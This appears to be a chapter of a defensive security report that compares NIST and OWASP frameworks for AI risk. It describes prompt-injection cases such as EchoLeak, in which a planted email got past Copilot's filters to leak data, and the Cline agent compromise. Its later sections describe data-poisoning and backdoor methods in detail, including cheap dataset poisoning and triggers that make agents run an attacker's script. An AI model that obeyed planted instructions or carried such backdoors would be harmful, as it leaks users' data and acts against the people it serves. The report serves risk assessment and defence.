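Vassilev and colleagues trace data poisoning to two early demonstrations, one in 2006 against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and the spam-filter attack of 2008. NIST first listed poisoning in a draft taxonomy in October 2019, 13 years after the first demonstration, and in a finished edition in January 2024. Most of this delay arose because NIST had no taxonomy before 2019, so it is a poor guide to how long NIST would take to add a new attack today.

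HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw gives a better idea of the delay. MITRE had published an analysis of it by 9 February 2026. The first NIST draft that could have taken account of it came out nine months later, and the final version is not out yet. For an attack published in April 2025, just after the last edition, the delay before the same draft would have been about 19 months.

The wait for a new edition matters less when a new attack belongs to a known class. The 2025 edition already covered indirect prompt injection, including the hijacking of agents, so a company that had worked through that entry would have known to distrust web pages. But the company would not have learned from the entry that planted text could make a lasting change to an agent's configuration. ATLAS supplies that kind of detail in its monthly releases.

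Publishing new editions slowly has advantages. The numbers in the 2025 index have not changed for more than a year and a half, so a company can cite them in a contract or an audit and expect the other side to find the same text. MITRE renamed at least one technique over the same period. NIST also gives outsiders weeks or months to object to a draft, and it can compare many papers on an attack, including those that refute earlier defences, before describing it. A sensible risk register might use NIST's classes as fixed headings and add ATLAS techniques beneath them as they appear.

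Review misses some mistakes, and the slow schedule leaves them in place. In June 2025 NIST noted an error in the new edition's attack index, on page x, but left the correction for a future revision, according to the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues.

The taxonomy is not completely independent of vendors or MITRE either. Two of the 2025 edition's six authors worked at Cisco, which sells security products, and four of the 2019 draft's five authors worked at MITRE.

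### What NIST says about the defences

In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues are unusually frank about the weaknesses of the defences they list. Besides the broken defences against evasion mentioned earlier, they cite a proof that detecting manipulated inputs is equivalent to classifying them correctly despite the manipulation, so detection is no easier. A second model that screens inputs for the first can help, but attackers can deceive it too, and it may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. Tests before release show how a model performs at one moment and may miss what an attacker with more time would find.

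Making a model more robust can also make it less accurate. If the mail-order company hardens its spam classifier against manipulated emails, the classifier may send more genuine complaints to the spam folder. NIST does not specify a correct balance, because it depends on how much each kind of error harms the organisation.

One defence, differential privacy, comes with a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise during training, or to published statistics, so that no single record has much influence on the result. In the basic version, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any given output by a factor of at most e^ε, where the parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so an attacker who sees the output learns very little about whether a particular customer's email was in the training data.

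But stronger privacy makes results less accurate, so organisations often choose much larger values of ε. Vassilev and colleagues cite the 2020 US census, for which the published data used ε = 19.61. By the formula above, this value permits a factor of more than 300 million. The guarantee covers the worst case. Actual privacy may be much better, so NIST also recommends testing it. Testers can plant recognisable false records in the training data and check whether the model reveals them. Even a strict setting does not prevent model extraction, because the method protects the data and not the model.

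No comparable guarantee exists for prompt injection, and NIST's lead author argues in a newer paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), that none is possible. The paper considers guardrails, the rules and filters that decide which prompts a system accepts. It extends a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. Vassilev concludes that any finite set of guardrails will let some forbidden prompts through. Less formally, the rules are finite, but a request can be disguised in endless ways, such as a poem, a role-play or a drawing made of keyboard characters.

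The proof gives attackers no method for finding such prompts, and a new rule can still stop an attack that previously worked. Vassilev therefore advises defenders to keep searching for new adversarial prompts and to update their guardrails. In June 2026, NIST (2026) presented the result as support for a "continuous-monitor-and-update" model of AI security. A taxonomy that appears every year or two cannot supply those updates, so a company that follows this advice also needs sources that are updated more often.

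The result has limited use in estimating risk, since it does not show how many successful prompts exist or how hard they are to find. It also concerns recognising bad prompts, which the mail-order company's limit on database access does not depend on. Like OWASP, Vassilev and colleagues recommend designing systems on the assumption that injections can succeed.

### From the taxonomy to risk decisions

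The taxonomy helps an officer with one part of a risk assessment, estimating how likely an attack is, because its entries on capabilities and knowledge describe what an attacker would need. A backdoor attack, for instance, usually requires control of both the training data and the later inputs, while the stored email attack requires only an email account. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the organisation and the use.

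NIST covers risk management in its Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), written by Megas and colleagues. The profile builds on the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a voluntary list of results that a security programme should achieve, grouped into six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. For each result, the profile adds priorities and considerations specific to AI.

One of these results, item ID.RA-02 under Identify, is that an organisation gets threat intelligence from information-sharing forums and other sources. The items after it cover recording threats, estimating their likelihood and impact, and using those estimates to set priorities. The mail-order company followed a similar cycle with its register. The framework does not prescribe particular sources, so the company could use ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and a sharing scheme together.

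The profile describes results, but a company still has to choose controls to achieve them. NIST is developing a series called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems to help with that choice. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to a particular kind of system. For the stored email, the company can use the taxonomy to identify the attack and the profile to check whether it has recorded and assessed it. An overlay would help it decide which access controls to apply to the assistant and how strictly.

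The profile is still a draft. NIST published the preliminary version in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. Megas and colleagues wrote that the comments would inform an "initial public draft", so the preliminary version is at least two steps from a final text. A company can already use the framework's six functions to organise its work, but the AI-specific priorities will probably change.

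## Prompt injection: OWASP's ranked list and the EchoLeak vulnerability

NIST's taxonomy lists prompt injection among 23 attacks without ranking them. OWASP, the community behind the AI security guide cited earlier, also publishes a ranked list, the Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications. Prompt injection has come first in all three editions. The first edition came out in August 2023, less than a year after the attack got its name.

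### How the attack got its name

In September 2022 the programmer Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to do so. Within days another programmer, Simon Willison, named the attack "prompt injection", after SQL injection. Both attacks exploit programs that insert a stranger's text into their own instructions.

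In these early cases the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not What You've Signed Up For*, showed that someone else could attack by planting instructions where a model would later read them, which they called indirect prompt injection. They tried it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and on applications they had built. In one demonstration, hidden text on a web page made Bing Chat try to coax the user into revealing their name. The paper also described fraud, the spread of malware and manipulated search summaries as possible results. It gave no success rates, so it showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

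### How OWASP makes its ranking

The list began as a draft by its founder, Steve Wilson. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter in an O'Reilly book, Wilson describes collecting research papers in spring 2023 and summarising them with ChatGPT. He then gave ChatGPT examples from OWASP's established top ten for web applications, asked for a similar list for language models, and sent the result to one of OWASP's founders.

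Volunteers had more say in the 2025 edition, which came out in November 2024. According to an OWASP newsletter (2024), members voted on the existing entries, proposed new ones and voted on those. The organisers then merged and cut the candidates before a final vote on the order. They put the raw votes on GitHub, where outsiders could check them.

Merging candidates takes judgement as well as counting. Members proposed two overlapping candidates about attackers extracting a system prompt. The newsletter's editor suggested dividing the subject among three existing entries, but the final edition gave it its own entry, in seventh place. Two candidates about autonomous agents did not become separate entries, although the newsletter had named agents as a rising concern.

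For the 2026 edition, OWASP checked the vote against records of past events for the first time. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, according to the security firm ReversingLabs, which interviewed Wilson. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for automatic classifiers to assign a category. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the records for one quarter, because the project leaders did not want a single unusual year of data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners.

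| Risk (2026 name) | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
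| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Insecure plugin design | 7 | – | – |
| Model theft | 10 | – | – |

Several entries changed their names and scope between editions, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Unbounded consumption, for example, began as denial of service and now covers any excessive use of a model that an attacker can provoke. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that model theft was no longer a separate entry in 2025, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* mentions model cloning among the consequences of unbounded consumption. It would therefore be a mistake for a supplier to delete model extraction from its register because OWASP had "dropped" it.

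OWASP also has a list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which it published on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, and updates on a separate schedule. Its entries include hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and rogue agents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the older list covers a model used as a component of an application, while the newer one covers a model that acts by itself. The mail-order company needs both lists because its assistant looks up orders and sends replies without supervision.

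OWASP's (2026) download page gives the current edition's publication date as 3 August 2026, while Infosecurity Magazine gives 4 August. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a post on a Taiwanese technology site, reports that the project's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August. A company that checked only that page would have used the old ranking.

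### What first place means

If OWASP had ranked the risks by recorded incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. Its rank therefore reflects expert concern much more than frequency.

The published weights don't fully explain prompt injection's first place either. It ranked first in the vote and at best eleventh in the records, so a weighted average of its ranks would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where a lower score is better. Sensitive information disclosure would score about 2 and take first place if it came near second on both counts, as the close agreement that Infosecurity Magazine describes would suggest. OWASP must have combined something other than plain ranks, such as the number of votes or broad tiers of risk.

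OWASP attributes the low number of incidents to a "defense effect", in which companies work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the number would also be low if few criminals tried the attack. Wilson also made the explanation less convincing when he said in the ReversingLabs interview that attackers were improving their injections faster than models were learning to detect them.

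The way people record incidents may explain part of the gap. OWASP's categories mix causes, such as injection, with consequences, such as disclosure, and with conditions that make an attack worse, such as excessive agency. If an emailed instruction makes the mail-order company's assistant leak fifty addresses, a public report may mention only the leak, and a classifier would then file it under sensitive information disclosure. Vulnerability databases also complicate this because they record flaws whether or not anyone has used them against a victim.

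By contrast, practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top of the incident record. It rose only from ninth to seventh on the list. Much of it involves no attacker, as when a model confidently reports a software fault that doesn't exist and an engineer spends hours looking for it.

Neither the vote nor the count directly measures how much harm a risk causes. Voters presumably consider harm, but each record counts once, whether it describes an embarrassing reply or a stolen database. The mail-order company can use the list to check for risks it has overlooked, but it should not divide its security budget according to the ranking.

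Both leaders of the 2026 edition work for security companies, which may have a commercial interest in the ranking. Wilson works for Exabeam, according to *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026), and Rock Lambros works for Zenity, which specializes in agent security. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Zenity's co-founder welcomed the rise of excessive agency to third place as the point where experts and incidents agreed most clearly. Zenity benefits from that conclusion, but the use of incident records makes it harder to dismiss the result as marketing.

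### EchoLeak: from report to repair

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could use Copilot to steal a company's internal data by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot about a work matter, the assistant searched the mailbox and might retrieve the attacker's message along with confidential documents. The message instructed the model to put sensitive information into an image link, which leaked the information when the employee's browser tried to load the image. Aim called this an "LLM scope violation" because text from an outsider led the model to use data that only insiders should see.

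Microsoft had anticipated parts of this attack. Copilot had a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for external links, and a rule limiting the sites from which the browser could load images. Aim's researchers found a way past each of them. An attacker with time to experiment could study the defences one at a time, even though they looked independent.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in Copilot on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. On 11 June, about five months after the first report, Microsoft published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, and Aim published its account. Microsoft said it knew of no customer who had been attacked. In ATLAS terms, EchoLeak was therefore a demonstration on a real product. It was serious because companies were already using Copilot with confidential files.

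EchoLeak falls under several of OWASP's categories. The attack began with prompt injection and resulted in information disclosure. Its last step, an image that loads automatically, belongs to improper output handling. Invicti reports that OWASP explicitly added this route to that entry in the 2026 edition, though the entry fell to tenth place. A company that worked only on the top few entries could miss the easiest place to interrupt such an attack.

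### What the CVE number and the score capture

A CVE number gives a flaw a single name that customers, researchers and security tools can all use. Microsoft did not always assign these numbers to flaws in its cloud services when customers had nothing to install, but in June 2024 it announced that it would do so for critical ones. Without that change, EchoLeak might not have had a public entry.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10 under CVSS, a standard formula for rating flaws. The base score combines how easy an attack is with how much harm it does. EchoLeak got the worst rating on every measure of ease because an attacker could work over the internet, without special conditions, an account or any action by the victim. Microsoft rated the loss of confidentiality as high and the loss of integrity as low, and judged that the harm extended beyond the vulnerable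 component.

Those judgements affect the score considerably. If asking Copilot an ordinary question counted as an action by the victim, the formula would give 8.2, which is high rather than critical. If Microsoft had instead decided that the harm stayed within the component and affected only confidentiality, it would give 7.5, also high. Reasonable assessors could disagree because these boundaries are hard to draw for an assistant that reads a whole mailbox.

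A CVSS base score also doesn't measure how likely an attack is or what a particular customer has at stake. CVSS lets customers adjust the score for their own circumstances. A firm whose Copilot could reach only published brochures might lower it sharply, while a law firm would have little reason to.

The larger limitation is that the entry describes only one product. In September 2025, the security firm Radware described ShadowLeak, in which a planted email made ChatGPT's research agent send private data to an attacker. The same month, Noma Security described ForcedLeak, in which text entered in a public web form made Salesforce's Agentforce do something similar. Microsoft's fix could not protect users of either product. The mail-order company would have found no mention of its assistant in CVE-2025-32711, although that assistant also read email from strangers, had access to private data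 and could send data out.

Other lists describe general classes of weakness. CWE, MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, has had an entry for untrusted text in a language model's prompt since late 2024. OWASP's 2026 edition links its ten risks to CWE, ATLAS and other frameworks, including a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities that OWASP is developing. A security officer who sees a new CVE about an assistant can follow such links to the general weakness and then check which of the company's systems share it.

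European reporting rules have a similar limitation. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report an actively exploited vulnerability in their products within 24 hours. Constantin notes that the act governs products, not how a customer deploys an agent. If the mail-order company gives a sound product too much access, the manufacturer may have no flaw to report.

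### Why the comparison with SQL injection breaks down

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by keeping the command separate from the visitor's text, though they still make mistakes that allow it. Wilson told ReversingLabs that in 2023 prompt injection also seemed largely avoidable with enough care, but Wilson no longer believes this.

In *Prompt Injection Is Not SQL Injection (It May Be Worse)*, published in December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. This is because a language model predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. Developers can mark one passage as an instruction and another as data, and train the model to respect the marks, but the model has no internal boundary that enforces the difference. The NCSC advises developers to reduce the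 likelihood and effect of attacks, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. It fears that if companies expect a complete fix, they will suffer a wave of data breaches like the one that followed the spread of SQL injection.

One reply is that a system can have the boundary even if the model lacks it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that uses two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a computer program. The other reads emails and documents but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks it from being sent anywhere the rules forbid. An injected instruction can still corrupt the second model's output, but it cannot add a step to the plan.

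The team tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The guarantee depends on someone writing good rules about where data may go, and it does not ensure that a summary of a manipulated document is true.

CaMeL suits cases where an employee gives an assistant a trusted request. The mail-order company's case is harder because the request itself arrives in a stranger's email. The company could replace the trusted request with a fixed procedure: identify the sender, open that customer's order, and write a reply. This would handle questions about late parcels, but it would be much less useful for unusual problems, which are presumably why the company bought a language model.

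CaMeL and the NCSC both assume that the model will be fooled, but they disagree about how much usefulness a company must give up as a result. OpenAI also wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams aimed at people. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a researcher with OWASP, was still calling it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

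### Attacks outside the laboratory

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often attackers use prompt injection. The best evidence comes from searches for planted text and a few well-documented incidents.

Some of the people who plant instructions are researchers rather than conventional criminals. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions for AI models to give the paper a favourable review. The text was often white on a white background. The papers' lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, and they evidently expected some reviewers to use a chatbot to do the reviewing.

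Some companies use the same idea to promote themselves. *Manipulating AI Memory for Profit* (2026), by Microsoft's security researchers, describes website buttons that offer to summarise a page with an AI assistant. The link behind the button also contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Over 60 days, the researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures cover attempts and do not show how many assistants followed the instruction.

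A February 2026 attack on Cline, an open-source programming assistant, had more serious consequences. The project used an AI agent to sort the problem reports that anyone could post on its GitHub page. The researcher Adnan Khan published a warning that instructions in a report's title could lead the agent to expose the project to attack. Someone used this weakness to obtain credentials for publishing Cline's software, and on 17 February released an altered version that installed OpenClaw on users' computers without asking. Users downloaded it around 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours it was available.

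The Cline attack happened eight days after MITRE published its OpenClaw investigation, in which it rated prompt injection only as Demonstrated. The attack also shows why incident counts can understate prompt injection. A database might reasonably file it under supply chain attacks, since most victims received a bad software package and never encountered the injected text.

### How well defences hold up

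Developers often test a defence against a fixed collection of known injections, but a real attacker can see that an attempt has failed and try another. Defences do much worse in studies that allow for this.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) designed attacks for each of eight defences. More than half of the attacks on each defence succeeded. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, some against prompt injection and others against attempts to bypass a model's safety training. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The new attacks, which used automated search and several other methods, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Human participants in a competition with $20,000 in prizes defeated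 every defence they faced.

These results show that a defence's low failure rate on a fixed test is weak evidence that it will stop a determined attacker. NIST drew the same conclusion from defences against evasion. The researchers had skill, time and often detailed knowledge of the defence, so their results don't mean that 90% of ordinary injections succeed.

Large public competitions give a better idea of how often attacks succeed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest against 22 AI agents in 44 scenarios. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 60,000 (about 3%) made an agent break its rules. Every agent failed at least some of the time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later contest that concentrated on planted text. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts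 on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, again about 3%. The rate varied from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least, so the choice of supplier affects the risk.

A success rate per attempt can understate the danger. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a benchmark of strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. With ten attempts, the attacker succeeded in 33.6% of cases, and with a hundred, in 63%. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would have succeeded more than 99% of the time. Some targets therefore resisted consistently while others failed after a few attempts, and a company cannot assume that its own assistant is in the first group.

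Anyone can send the mail-order company a hundred emails, so the company should test its assistant with repeated, varied attempts and limit how many messages a stranger can send. It should also ask its supplier for the attack success rate and how many attempts the attacker was allowed. In a separate test of browser use, with additional safeguards, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for the same model.

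### Deciding what to do about it

These results support OWASP's advice to limit what a model can do after a successful injection. Wilson recommends read-only tools, access limited to what the current user may see, a checkpoint outside the model that enforces the rules, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. In October 2025, Meta proposed a simpler test, the "Agents Rule of Two". An agent that works without human supervision should be able to do at most two of three things: read untrusted text, access private data, and change things or communicate with outsiders.

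The mail-order company's assistant has all three. Under Meta's rule, an employee should approve its replies, which would use up much of the time the assistant saves. The company could require approval only when a reply contains personal data or the assistant has searched old emails. The other replies would still carry some risk, which somebody at the company would have to accept.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software firm Lumenize, disagrees that restriction is the right direction. He told ReversingLabs that an agent needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps. He also argued that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because its behaviour is new every time it runs, and recommended faster detection and correction of failures. Monitoring would help the mail-order company notice a series of strange emails. But the company cannot get a customer's address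 back once it has reached a fraudster, so limits on access have to come first for this risk.

Such limits also last longer than a filter built around known injections. OWASP's 2026 edition added instructions hidden in images, audio and video to its entry on prompt injection. If customers start sending photographs of damaged parcels, the company will have to test those as well, but the rule that the assistant can open only the sender's own records will not need to change.

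## Data poisoning: how research changed the estimate of a threat

Public records contain very few confirmed cases of data poisoning. One in ATLAS dates from 2020, when researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. According to PromptRiskDB, many near-identical samples had reached a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time, and somebody had used a code-rewriting tool to vary them. Security companies train detectors on samples from such platforms, so this may have been an attempt to corrupt the detectors, although the samples alone are not evidence that any detector got worse.

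Because incidents are rare, estimates of the threat rest mostly on experiments. ATLAS's maturity levels don't help much, since an attack can come to require far fewer resources without moving up a level. A company can record such changes in its own threat register if it lists what an attacker would need in each entry.

The mail-order company's entry on poisoning covers two models, the spam classifier and the language model behind the support assistant. Any stranger can add to the classifier's training data by sending mail. The language model's supplier probably trained it largely on text from the public web. To poison that model, an attacker must get enough text into the supplier's collection to have an effect. Research since 2023 has changed estimates of how easily attackers can get text in and how much they need.

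### Buying a share of a dataset

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a share of the training data. One much-cited experiment on language models assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of that data. If an attack needs a fixed share, larger models are safer, because developers train them on more data and the attacker has to supply proportionally more.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether attackers could get access to training data, which hundreds of earlier papers had taken for granted. They first studied large image datasets such as LAION-400M, which are lists of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the images separately. Some addresses belong to domains whose owners have stopped paying for them. An attacker who buys such a domain can replace the images, and everyone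 who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the replacements. They estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets.

Their second method exploits the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots. Wikipedia regularly publishes a snapshot of all its articles, and the program that makes it goes through them in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the false text stays in the snapshot even after they remove it from the website.

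Both methods were cheap and required little skill, but Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. An attacker who bought a domain would control only the images, while some earlier experiments had assumed control of the captions too. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets added integrity checks after the researchers warned them, so part of the $60 attack became harder as soon as it was public. The study gave security officers in 2023 good reason to stop assuming that outsiders could not reach the data. But the amount of text needed to poison a large language model still looked prohibitive.

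### 250 documents

That estimate changed in October 2025. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same number of documents could poison models of different sizes. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Two of its members, Davies and Gal (2025), announced the results on 9 October.

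The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and trained every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

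Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The researchers intended these documents to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model encounters the trigger. In this case, the behaviour was producing gibberish. They measured it by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. Even an increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text.

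The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, typically raising perplexity by more than 200. With 500, the four sizes acquired the backdoor at almost the same stage of training. The extra clean text had not protected the larger models. If anything, Anthropic's published charts show the smallest model learning the backdoor last and most weakly from 250 documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

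The poisoned documents in the main experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares this fixed number of 250 documents with the number an attacker would need to make up 0.1% of the training data.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Documents needed for 0.1% | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
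| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 23,800 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

Under the older assumption, the attacker's work would grow about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but in the experiment it did not grow. For a training set of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be almost six million documents, while 250 would be enough if the pattern held. The experiment stopped at 260 billion tokens, so applying its result to 10 trillion is an extrapolation.

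The experiments had other limits. Gibberish is a nuisance rather than a danger, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The team also put the documents directly into the training data, so the attack never had to get past a developer's filters.

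Anthropic argues that the result helps attackers less than it seems, because they mainly struggle to get any text into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make it longer. The objection is fair, but access may not be so difficult. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's team that well-timed edits could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia, equal to about 0.27% of Dolma, a common collection of training text. An attacker who needs only 250 documents would have to edit a tiny fraction of that.

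The mail-order company's officer can now replace "must control 0.1% of the data" with "a few hundred documents may be enough for a simple behaviour". The officer can keep the severity low for now, since an assistant that answers a strange word with nonsense does little harm.

### More harmful backdoors

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more harmful backdoor in models with up to 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on 100 billion tokens of web text, some of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a user's computer. An agent that encountered the trigger was meant to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time without changing the model.

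The more dangerous of their two triggers was an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic", which an innocent user might include in a request. The most effective poison was ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a routine repair that mentioned the command in passing. When this kind of poison made up 0.1% of the training data, the largest agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest agent. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on general benchmarks.

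But 0.1% meant roughly 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500, with a rare string of characters as the trigger, and the agent produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in a comparable run with all 500,000. The 2,500 documents were short, but together they contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents that had reliably produced gibberish. Making a model take a harmful action therefore seems much harder than making it produce gibberish. However, the 1.4% comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison produced the command even less often, on 0.8% of prompts. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether this behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data.

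Evidence on whether later training removes a backdoor is mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the same type of training barely changed the backdoor's success rate, although both teams took their preference data from the same Anthropic collection. One possible reason is that this data teaches models to avoid harmful answers. That would directly counteract a backdoor planted among examples of refusals, but the data contains little about file paths.

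A supplier therefore cannot rely on later training to remove poisoning from its model. The 92.7% is less alarming for the mail-order company because its assistant cannot run commands. The officer should raise the severity for any agent that can run them.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

The fixed-count result suggested that clean data might not dilute poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even activate the poison. They told a language model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, still answered every question in English. They then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users. Trained on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time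 when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

The poison could work without visible German because a model can pick up traits from the output of another copy of itself, even when the text seems unrelated. But the strengthening effect does not depend on this. Clarke and colleagues also trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits with a white patch in one corner and the false label "7". The classifier then mistook 9.8% of other patched digits for sevens. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

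Their explanation is that the name Michael and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so those lists don't show which of them goes with German. The model tends to associate German with the task, and the effect then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists include the same task without German, which makes the name the more likely cause.

A simple regression model expresses this in one formula. The strength of the backdoor, as a fraction of the full trait, is

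L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)).

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones, while q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely their tasks match. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015, and L rises to about 76%. These values are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but they don't prove the explanation, because the constants are only illustrative.

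The formula also implies that unrelated clean data should not help, and in the German experiment, general instructions used in place of the clean number lists had no effect. The attack required about 500 poisoned examples, even with 100,000 clean ones, and a trigger that was absent from the clean data. The language experiments covered only fine-tuning of two small open models, so nobody knows whether the same thing happens when a developer trains a large model from scratch.

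The measured effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. The team used examples of a model cheating on a task, with instructions to care only about passing the grading script. Under those instructions, a model trained on this data alone gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. A model trained on a mix of this data and clean examples gave them 15.7% of the time.

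Even so, the result undermines a common check. A company that buys training data might fine-tune a test model on the new data alone and accept the data if the model behaves well. The same data could produce a backdoor when mixed with the company's own clean examples, so the company needs to test a model trained on the final mixture.

### The Pravda network

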